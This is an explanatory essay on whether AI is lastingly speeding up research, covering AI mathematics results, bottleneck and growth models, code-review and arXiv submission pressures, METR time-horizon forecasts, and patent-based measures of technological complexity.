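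Later developments were less bleak than Tao's warning. By November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had a stronger Navier–Stokes result, and together with Matei Coiculescu they had written a readable proof of a similar breakdown in the related Euler equations. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranks the Euler proof as the best digested of the three results and the Riemann proof as the least. Mathematicians will need time to digest the Riemann proof before they can use its ideas.

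Other AI results have already led to new work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within weeks, mathematicians had improved the result, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another famous Erdős conjecture. A lasting rise in the rate of discovery would look like this, with each result making others easier to find. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also settles many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming it was true. That gain can happen only once, because mathematicians had already done the work of deriving those theorems.

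The strongest argument that AI isn't just working through a fixed supply of suitable problems is how quickly the range of problems it can solve has changed. Bloom estimates that before August 2026, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems as hard as those on his list of 68. People and AI systems then solved 17 in under three months. If the supply had been fixed, the later successes should have been easier or fewer. Instead, each generation of models seems to bring harder problems within reach. If this continues, the rate of discovery would stay high for as long as models kept improving, and could fall soon after they stopped.

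AI could keep improving even if each new model solved fewer problems from an old list. Suppose every new model solved 9.3% of what remained of OpenAI's 4,000 problems. The first would solve 372, the second 337 and the tenth only 155. The remaining problems would also be harder on average, so later models would have to be considerably better to maintain that percentage.

Problems that people pose from now on are therefore a better test. If the rise is lasting, AI should solve a steady or growing share of each year's new problems on the same budget, and mathematicians should keep finding new questions worth asking. If it is a one-time harvest of older problems, solutions should arrive in bursts after each new model, important solutions should become less frequent, and the new problems should be mostly variations on old ones.

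Evidence of faster discovery will take longer to appear outside mathematics. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That tenfold increase would show up in drug approvals even if trials remained slow. In hurricane forecasting, a lasting rise in the rate of progress would mean extending useful forecasts by another day well before the late 2030s. If the next day takes a full decade again, AI will have given forecasting a one-time gain of ten years' progress without a lasting increase in its pace.

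## What limits research when ideas and text are cheap?

Amodei's tenfold speed-up in biology would require almost every step of research to get faster, because a project can't finish until its slowest necessary step does. Suppose a project takes 80 days of reading, coding, analysis and writing, plus 20 days for an experiment. If AI makes the 80 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days instead of 100, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that work instantly, the experiment would still take 20 days, so the project could be at most five times faster.

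Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In the example, the experiment now takes 71% of the project's time. Doubling the AI's speed again would save only 4 days, while halving the length of the experiment would save 10.

A laboratory can also move money to the slow part of research, which Benjamin Jones (2025) allows for in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Suppose machines account for a third of both the time and the cost of research. If they became infinitely productive, projects would take two thirds as long, making them 1.5 times faster. Spending the savings on the remaining work would make that work 1.5 times faster too, so progress would be 2.25 times faster overall. This assumes that money can speed up the remaining work, which is truer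 of interviews than of growing cells.

Benjamin Jones cites estimates from hundreds of fields in which bottlenecks are typically about this strong. Those estimates are based on how team members' contributions combine, so they are only indirect evidence about AI and experiments. He also argues more simply that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

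### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones, who built the model of recipes, has since put bottlenecks at the centre of a model of economic growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate total output $Y$ from the output $Y_i$ of each task:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The parameter $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Whenever $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is a "weak link". Even with an infinite amount of every task except one, total output would equal only the output of that one.

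If AI did some group of tasks infinitely well, and those tasks now account for a share $s$ of GDP, it would multiply GDP by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Work that people could do remotely at a computer is, by their rough estimate, a third of GDP, and doing it infinitely well would raise GDP by less than 20%. If $\sigma$ were 0.75, this second gain would be almost 240%, so the estimates depend heavily on $\sigma$.

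These figures leave out AI's effect on research. In the full model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. If machines keep improving at their past pace, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060. But if people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

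The numbers are provisional. Agrawal and colleagues cite an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which the gain after 40 years was 19% instead of 13%. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, and when. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

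The model is also a better guide to GDP than to knowledge. It assumes that the economy buys research with its general output, so AI takes over research at the same pace as everything else. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classes. These tasks can slow GDP growth without slowing physics, so knowledge could grow much faster than the economy. However, Charles Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that research has a weak link of its own, because people must still decide what hypothesis to test.

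### If AI takes over the slow part too

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI developers' forecasts to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. Optimists reply that the share of slow tasks will shrink as AI takes over more work. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Charles Jones assumes.

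In the 100-day project, a smaller slow share changes the result like this:

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Limit, however fast AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The shape of the growth curve also depends on how the slow share changes over time. If that share halved every five years, the maximum speed of research would grow exponentially, doubling every five years. If it stopped shrinking at 5%, research could never run more than 20 times faster than before, and its pace would level off.

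History supports the reply, but not its timing. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity would not have happened. But the share of tasks left to people fell from 67% to 19% over those 73 years, halving about every 40 years. An explosion within a couple of decades would need a much faster decline.

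In Benjamin Jones's model, research would progress 4 times faster if infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of the tasks that human researchers do now, and 225 times faster if it took over 90%. He expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and says gains in drug development and particle physics may be modest. The evidence so far fits this, since AI's clearest effect on discovery has been in mathematics.

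### Much more code, slightly more software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers' tools record every stage of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools combined, including agents that work alone, output rose at every stage, but by less and less:

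| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits therefore became a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ between AI's output and the human effort that follows it at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. They also checked four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

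Part of the loss may come from the measures used. AI may write longer code for the same job, and a team that releases a new version every month can put twice as much into each one. The flat usage figures are harder to explain this way, although people have limited time for apps, however good they are.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that got far more code through review. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double their completed code changes within a year. Ten months later, the number per developer had roughly doubled. The researchers compared developers before and after they began using AI and attribute an increase of about 50% to the tools, though developers chose when to start and how much to use them. The share of changes later reversed did not rise.

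But each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company avoided a bottleneck partly by having people check less. The steady reversal rate suggests that this did little harm at first. However, people reverse a change only when they notice a problem, and lighter review makes problems easier to miss.

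Automated review also creates work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid. The study found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more code.

### Limits on submissions

Scientific papers face a similar problem, and volunteers do much of the checking. arXiv's moderators decide only whether a paper is suitable for the server, which takes far less work than peer review. Even so, submissions in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris, and Gault (2026) reports that moderators were struggling to keep up. In July, arXiv had warned authors that they could be suspended for a year for submitting unchecked AI output, such as invented references (CERN Courier, 2026).

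On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while the server improves its moderation. Times Higher Education reported that arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions that month. If submissions had kept growing by 40% a year, the total would have been about 42,900, allowing for October's extra day. The cap may have prevented several hundred submissions, but one month of data is too little to tell.

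The cap also has gaps. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) points out that rejected papers count towards an author's limit but papers submitted by a co-author do not. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the rule by having different members submit. The cap does not limit growth from more people submitting one or two papers each.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to make authors do more of the checking. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public under the authors' names, and requires a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

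Earlier editions drew about 800 submissions, but the conference's public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. At three reviews per paper, the conference would need almost 5,000 reviews instead of about 2,400. The video requirement gives authors a reason to understand a paper before they submit it, though it doesn't directly reduce the number of reviews.

Queues like these slow the spread of knowledge more than they slow discovery. A correct result is still a discovery even if nobody has reviewed it, but other researchers are less likely to find, trust and build on it.

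### Checking by computer

AI can also do some of the checking. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. One set of proofs shows that test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The seL4 proofs cover much more of what the software does, so the two efforts are not directly comparable, but few projects had the resources for such work before.

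For results of this kind, the amount of checking can grow with computing power. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too long for a referee to read, yet certifying it took a day. This is strong evidence that human checking does not permanently limit research in mathematics or in parts of programming.

A computer can confirm only that a proof establishes the stated claim. Someone still has to decide whether the claim matters and whether it means what people think it means. Most of science has no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean, because a flawless argument that a drug should work doesn't show that it works.

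### Experiments, trials and energy

People have to test a drug to find out whether it works, and some tests have a minimum length. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. AI helped design rentosertib quickly, but the drug may need another three to four years to reach approval.

Long trials delay discoveries but don't necessarily reduce how many are made each year. If twice as many drugs entered ten-year trials each year, twice as many could complete them ten years later. But as in Weitzman's model, testing capacity limits the rate of discovery, and here that capacity depends on the number of patients, laboratories and instruments. AI can still make each test more useful. If AI raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs.

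Waiting for experiments matters more when each discovery depends on the last. Suppose each round of experiments takes five years and doubles what a field knows. Knowledge then grows by about 15% a year. An AI system that planned each round instantly could not raise that rate unless it also made the rounds shorter or more informative.

Energy limits both AI and experiments. Every copy of an AI researcher needs chips and electricity, and Agrawal and colleagues count energy among the bottlenecks to building larger models. More efficient software lets AI do more thinking with the same electricity, but it cannot replace a particle accelerator or a telescope. In Benjamin Jones's example, infinitely productive machines made progress 2.25 times faster. If AI could do only half of the machines' work, and the rest still required instruments, buildings and materials, progress would be only 1.44 times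 faster.

### Could AI slow science down?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in July 2025 that AI might slow scientific progress. They compared the push to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is that scientists can read only so many papers. They cite Chu and Evans, who found that when a field publishes many papers, attention stays on the already famous ones and new ideas have difficulty gaining attention. Large fields may also be more mature, which could explain some of this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will concentrate attention further, but Bing's chatbot led readers to less-cited papers, which is evidence against this.

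Errors also limit research. Even before generative AI, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found none that produced a clinically useful tool. Researchers who build on such work waste time as well. These examples show how badly people can use AI, but not that its harms outweigh its benefits, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could also help find errors.

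Their deepest concern is that AI will produce answers without understanding. The Earth-centred model of the universe survived partly because it predicted the planets' movements well. In a recent experiment, an AI model trained on 10 million orbits predicted orbits accurately without learning the law of gravity. The mathematician William Thurston described a related danger. He proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that students stopped studying the subject, although many interesting questions remained. If AI solves a field's famous problems, people may likewise lose the incentive to learn what they need for the next ones.

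A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the essay was about AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it challenged were talking about very different future systems. The results of 2026 strengthen that reply, at least in mathematics, where AI has produced major discoveries as well as papers. They don't settle the concern about understanding, because mathematicians have yet to fully understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

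*AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* similarly argues that AI helps scientists' careers but narrows science. It relies on the study by Hao and colleagues, which does not prove that AI narrows science.

Narayanan and Kapoor see one possible benefit in the surge of papers. Once a paper takes almost no effort to write, universities may have to stop judging researchers by how many they publish.

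## Can the data tell an exponential from an S-curve?

If reviewers, experiments or energy set a ceiling on research, growth should slow at some point. But an S-curve gives little sign of its ceiling until it has covered a good part of the distance. Take three curves that start at 10 with an intrinsic growth rate of 10% a year ($k = 0.1$). One is exponential and the other two are logistic:

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
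|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 74 | 73 | 69 |
| 50 | 1,484 | 1,294 | 600 |
| 100 | about 220,000 | 9,566 | 995 |

After 20 years, all three would look the same on most charts. The gap follows a simple rule. If an exponential $E$ and a logistic $L$ share the same starting size $A_0$ and the same $k$, then

$$\frac{E}{L} - 1 = \frac{E - A_0}{K}$$

By year 20 the exponential has grown by 64, which puts it 6.4% above the S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and 0.6% above the one with a ceiling of 10,000. With measurements accurate to 5%, no one could detect the higher ceiling before about year 39, even if they knew $k$ exactly.

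### Small errors, very different ceilings

Suppose the true ceiling is 1,000, and a researcher who knows the starting size and $k$ estimates the ceiling from the stock in year 20. A measurement that is 5% too low gives an estimate of about 530, and one that is 5% too high gives about 4,800. If the measurement is 7% too high, it lies above the exponential curve, so no ceiling fits.

In practice the researcher has to estimate $k$ too, which makes the two curves even harder to tell apart. An exponential growing at 9.7% a year stays within 1.4% of the logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 for the whole 20 years. By year 50 the exponential has reached about 1,280, more than twice the logistic's 600.

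The ceiling of a fitted S-curve can depend on how the data are grouped. Jin and colleagues fitted one S-curve to the total number of well-known AI systems, and separate S-curves to the numbers from universities, from companies and from collaborations between the two. The combined curve and the sum of the separate curves both give about 770 systems for 2023. But the combined curve levels off at about 1,740 systems, nearly 40% higher than the separate curves' total of about 1,260.

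### What a change in the growth rate rules out

Changes in the growth rate can rule out some curves. The percentage growth rate of a logistic stock always falls. arXiv's monthly submissions are additions to a stock, and under a logistic their growth rate is $k(1 - 2A/K)$, where $A$ is the stock so far and $K$ is its ceiling, so it falls too. Since the growth rate of arXiv's submissions rose from under 10% a year to 40%, they can't be described by a single exponential or by a single logistic with any ceiling.

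At least three explanations remain. LLMs may have caused a one-time jump, after which submissions resume their old growth from a higher level, which would mean about 44,000 papers in September 2027. Submissions may instead keep growing by 40%, which would mean about 56,500 papers that month. Or a second S-curve may have started on top of the first, in which case growth will slow again, but it is too early to estimate when.

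Growth might also be hyperbolic. Ord's equation fits the three September counts exactly if $r$ is about 2.8, but it then reaches infinity in July 2027, a prediction that will fail soon. The fit is no evidence for the equation, because the equation has three adjustable numbers and there are only three counts. arXiv's new cap on submissions complicates all these comparisons, since it can hold the count down however much people write.

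A falling growth rate is harder to interpret than a rising one, because linear growth also slows in percentage terms but has no ceiling. A slowdown from 5% to 4% a year is evidence against a steady exponential, but not yet evidence for an S-curve.

### The length of tasks that AI can finish

There is a similar dispute about AI's abilities. They are not a measure of knowledge, but new measurements arrive often enough to test forecasts within a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method behind the best-known series:

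1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long their successful attempts take.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve to its chance of success as tasks get longer for humans. The length at which it would succeed half the time is its 50% time horizon.
3. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons by release date, which is the same as fitting an exponential to the horizons.

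The logistic curve in step 2 describes how one model performs as tasks get longer, not how models improve over the years. In step 3, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential fitted this trend much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR chose not to fit a logistic to the trend because growth showed no sign of slowing and small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

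In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) replied in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a sigmoid, or S-curve, fits METR's data better. They used the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve grows fastest in absolute terms at its inflection point, on 6 June 2025, so by their account growth had already begun to slow.

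The result depends heavily on the scale used to measure errors. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, so a 20-minute error on a recent model counts far more than a tenfold error on a model with a one-minute horizon. The last few models therefore mostly determine their curve. Its average error is about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential, but METR did not fit its curve to minimise errors in minutes. Kang and colleagues put their exponential at the same disadvantage. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

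They also propose a model with a cause behind it:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b\,(1 + \gamma_2\, r)$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, $b$ is the ability of the basic language model, $r$ is what it gains from training in step-by-step reasoning, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. Both $b$ and $r$ follow S-curves. On this account, reasoning took over as the source of progress just as gains in basic models slowed, so two successive S-curves looked like one exponential. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for $b$ and 6 June 2026 for $r$. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then levels off.

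Ge and colleagues found that this version fitted far better than one in which $b$ and $r$ both grow exponentially. But that exponential version scored over eight times worse than METR's plain exponential, which is its special case with $\gamma_2 = 0$. A flexible curve cannot fit worse than its special case if both minimise the same error. These scores are therefore better evidence of how each curve was fitted than of whether growth is slowing.

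### How the forecasts did

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The two models released closest to the single sigmoid's inflection date of 6 June 2025, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the sigmoid implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

METR had already published a higher measurement in December 2025, when it added Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at 289 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more tasks, raised this to 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729, so a ceiling of 200 minutes was still possible. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above that ceiling.

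The two-part model lasted longer. Its ceiling should be a little over twice its level in June 2026, when reasoning was at its midpoint. METR's seven-month trend gives about 6 hours for that month, so the ceiling is perhaps 13 hours. On 20 November METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have horizons of about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

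| Forecast or measurement | Time horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, single sigmoid | at most about 3.3 hours |
| Ge and colleagues, two-part model | at most about 13 hours |
| METR's trend for 2019–2025 | under 20 hours |
| Measured | about 40 hours |

All three forecasts were too low, and the S-curves were furthest off. Cotra, who had allowed in January for a possible acceleration, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year and a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

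An exponential with a seven-month doubling time also stopped fitting the data, because growth got faster. In its January update, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. As with arXiv, a rising growth rate rules out a single logistic curve, but not a new S-curve whose ceiling is still far away.

### How far to trust the measurements

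The recent horizons are much less certain than the early ones. METR's old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The new set has longer tasks, but most of the human times are estimates. The choice of tasks also affects the growth rate. The January update alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

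ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 40 hours by 2.3 gives about 17 hours, which is still above both S-curves' ceilings. A possible bias that remains untested is that METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong.

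Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people also affects the shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models covered most of this easier range between GPT-4o in May 2024, at about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at about 60. This probably makes the acceleration in 2024 look larger than it was, but it doesn't explain why horizons kept doubling so fast afterwards.

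Other kinds of work may follow a different curve. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not change the growth rate, but between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months of data from one company are too little to fit a curve to, but they are a reason not to apply METR's doubling time to research as a whole.

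METR's new tasks include some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of the tests useful. Faisal adds that the best model was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. That is progress, but grades like these cannot show whether it is exponential.

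### Choosing between curves

The most useful test is to fit each curve to data up to some date, publish the forecasts and compare them with later measurements. This works only if the forecasts differ. Until July 2026, METR's trend and the two-part model of Ge and colleagues predicted nearly the same horizons, so no measurement before then could have favoured one unless both were wrong. Researchers can run a similar test on old data by setting aside the last part of a series, as Kang and colleagues did. Jin and colleagues scored all their curves on the same data they had used to fit them, which left two curves with opposite forecasts practically tied.

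The comparison should also include a straight line, a series of exponentials with different rates, a sum of S-curves and Ord's equation with $r$ left free, since all of these are plausible for knowledge. Each fit should minimise the same error, preferably once on the original scale and once on logarithms. If the best-fitting curve differs between the two scales, we can't yet tell from the data which curve is right.

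The pattern of a curve's errors also helps show whether it fits. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post about several AI benchmarks, points out that one fitted exponential lies above all eight of the latest models, which would be unlikely if the errors were random. It also notes that another exponential was due to pass 100% within weeks, on a test where 100% is the maximum.

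The post goes too far in concluding that AI's progress is logistic. Any score with a maximum has to level off as models get close to that maximum, even if their abilities keep growing exponentially. The S-shape may come from the test, much as the KQI's straight line comes largely from its formula.

A maximum score is a well-founded ceiling because anyone can name it before the curve bends. arXiv's cap of two papers a month per submitter also sets one. The monthly count cannot exceed twice the number of submitters, so a forecaster can estimate the limit by counting people, though the limit would disappear if arXiv dropped the rule. A ceiling that comes only from fitting a curve can move with each new data point, as Modis's peak did when he added one milestone.

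The two-part model levels off because each technique eventually runs out of easy gains, but this doesn't determine how high the ceiling is. Ge and colleagues say that their plateau assumes no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and that judging whether one will come takes knowledge of the field. Horizons have kept growing since then, but the measurements don't show whether this was due to a new breakthrough or because reasoning had more room to improve than the curve implied. To find out, researchers would have to measure each technique's contribution separately, for example by testing the same models with reasoning on and off.

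## How fast technological complexity has risen

Estimating how fast technological complexity has risen requires a way to measure it. One option is to count lines of code. Broekel (2019), in *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies*, notes that Microsoft's Windows grew from 3–4 million lines in version 3.1 to more than 40 million in Vista, about fifteen years later. That is a doubling roughly every four years. But a longer program isn't always more intricate, and the measure doesn't apply to technologies such as drugs or turbines.

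Researchers usually measure technological complexity with patents, because patents cover most kinds of technology and go back to the nineteenth century. Examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies it involves. Researchers have used these codes to build three main measures of complexity, which often give conflicting results.

### Components that are hard to combine

Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson proposed in 2001 that a technology is complex if its components are hard to combine. They treat each code as a component and two codes on the same patent as a combination. The ease of combining component $i$ is

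$$E_i = \frac{\text{number of other components combined with } i \text{ so far}}{\text{number of earlier patents containing } i}$$

If 100 earlier patents contain a component and inventors have combined it with 50 others, $E_i$ is 0.5. If they have combined it with 5, $E_i$ is 0.05. A patent's difficulty is the number of its components divided by the sum of their $E_i$. A patent with two components therefore has a difficulty of 2 if each $E_i$ is 0.5, and 20 if each is 0.05. In a later study, Fleming and Sorenson found that their measure agreed well with how difficult inventors said the work had been.

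However, a combination may be rare because nobody wants it. *Measuring technological complexity* (Broekel, 2017) gives the example of putting a car's electronic navigation in a horse-drawn chariot, which would be fairly easy but has almost no market.

### Technologies that few places can make

In 2009, César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann used their "method of reflections" to infer the complexity of products from the countries that export them. Balland and Rigby (2017), in *The Geography of Complex Knowledge*, applied the method to more than two million American patents from 1975 to 2010, with cities in place of countries.

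A city specialises in a technology if that technology makes up a larger share of the city's patents than of all American patents. Let $M_{ci}$ be 1 if city $c$ specialises in technology $i$, and 0 otherwise. A city's diversity, $K_{c,0}$, is the number of technologies it specialises in. A technology's ubiquity, $K_{i,0}$, is the number of cities that specialise in it. The method then takes averages over and over:

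$$K_{c,n} = \frac{1}{K_{c,0}}\sum_i M_{ci}K_{i,n-1} \qquad K_{i,n} = \frac{1}{K_{i,0}}\sum_c M_{ci}K_{c,n-1}$$

In the first round, each city's score is the average ubiquity of its technologies, and each technology's score is the average diversity of its cities. Each later round averages the previous round's scores, until the rankings stop changing. If two technologies each have ten cities specialising in them, the technology whose cities also have other rare specialities ends up with the higher score.

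Most of the top-ranked technologies for 2001–2010 were in computing and electronics. Cities also rank differently by complexity than by patent count. Detroit came 39th for patents per worker but 209th for complexity.

These scores can't show how fast complexity has grown, because they only compare technologies with one another. If every technology became twice as intricate and the same cities kept making the same technologies, no score would change. A technology may also be rare for reasons other than complexity, such as being new or depending on local natural conditions.

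### Patterns of connection

Broekel's own measure, structural diversity, is based on how much information it takes to describe how a technology's components connect, not on rarity. A table is simple because all four legs attach to the top. A design whose parts connect in many different ways takes longer to describe.

Broekel scored 655 technologies using 3.1 million European patent applications. For each technology and year, the calculation has four steps:

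1. Collect all patents from a three-year period that have at least one code belonging to the technology.
2. Draw a network in which each code is a node, and link two codes if they appear together on any of these patents.
3. Keep the largest connected part of the network and take up to 50 samples from it, each by following links at random for 150 steps.
4. Calculate a network diversity score for each sample and average the scores. Then take the logarithm and reverse its sign, so that a higher number means a more complex technology.

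The network diversity score comes from Emmert-Streib and Dehmer (2012), in *Exploring Statistical and Population Aspects of Network Complexity*, who designed it to tell ordered, complex and random networks apart. In Broekel's version, the score of one sample is

$$\frac{\alpha\, r}{v_m\, v_\lambda}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the number of modules (tightly linked groups of nodes) divided by the number of nodes, and $r$ is the number of connected sets of three nodes divided by the number of connected sets of four. $v_m$ is the variance of the module sizes divided by their mean. $v_\lambda$ is the same ratio for the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian matrix, a table of its links, and is larger when some nodes have many more links than others.

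Two imaginary technologies each have ten components and ten links. In the regular one, the components form a ring. In the varied one, a hub links to four single parts and to one corner of a triangle of parts. A second corner of the triangle links to a chain of two more parts.

| | Ring | Varied network |
|---|---|---|
| Module sizes | 3, 3 and 4 | 5, 3 and 2 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $r$ | 10/10 = 1 | 16/23 = 0.70 |
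| $v_m$ | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| $v_\lambda$ | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| Network diversity score | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Structural diversity | −1.0 | 1.9 |

The varied network scores higher mainly because its modules differ more in size.

The formula doesn't always match the idea behind it. In a star with nine parts around a hub, $r$ falls to 0.43 and $v_\lambda$ rises to 4.67. Both changes move the score towards complexity, even though Broekel's standard example of a simple design, a table, is also a star. Broekel acknowledges that the score does not directly measure the variety of patterns.

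### What European patents show

The median structural diversity of the 655 technologies rose in most years between 1980 and 2015. Simple technologies did not disappear, and some scored well below the 1980 median even in 2015. Broekel also compared each technology's structural diversity with its other characteristics, using rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

- **Age:** Technologies with newer patents are more complex. The correlation between complexity and the age of the patents has been around −0.47 since 1992.
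- **Research:** Complex technologies have more patents, which Broekel uses as a rough stand-in for research effort. The correlation rose from 0.45 in 1980 to 0.69 in 2015.
- **Collaboration:** Complex technologies have more inventors per patent, with a correlation of about 0.4 since the late 1980s.

Some of the rise may come from the growing number of patents, because each new patent can add links to the network. Before 1985, the largest connected part contained less than half of a typical technology's codes, so the early scores describe only fragments of many technologies. By 1997, it contained more than three quarters.

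When Broekel controlled for the number of codes on each patent, the link between complexity and age shrank by almost half, and the link between complexity and the number of inventors shrank by about two thirds, though both remained statistically significant. That analysis compares technologies within the same year, so it doesn't show how much of the rise in complexity over time would remain after the same adjustment.

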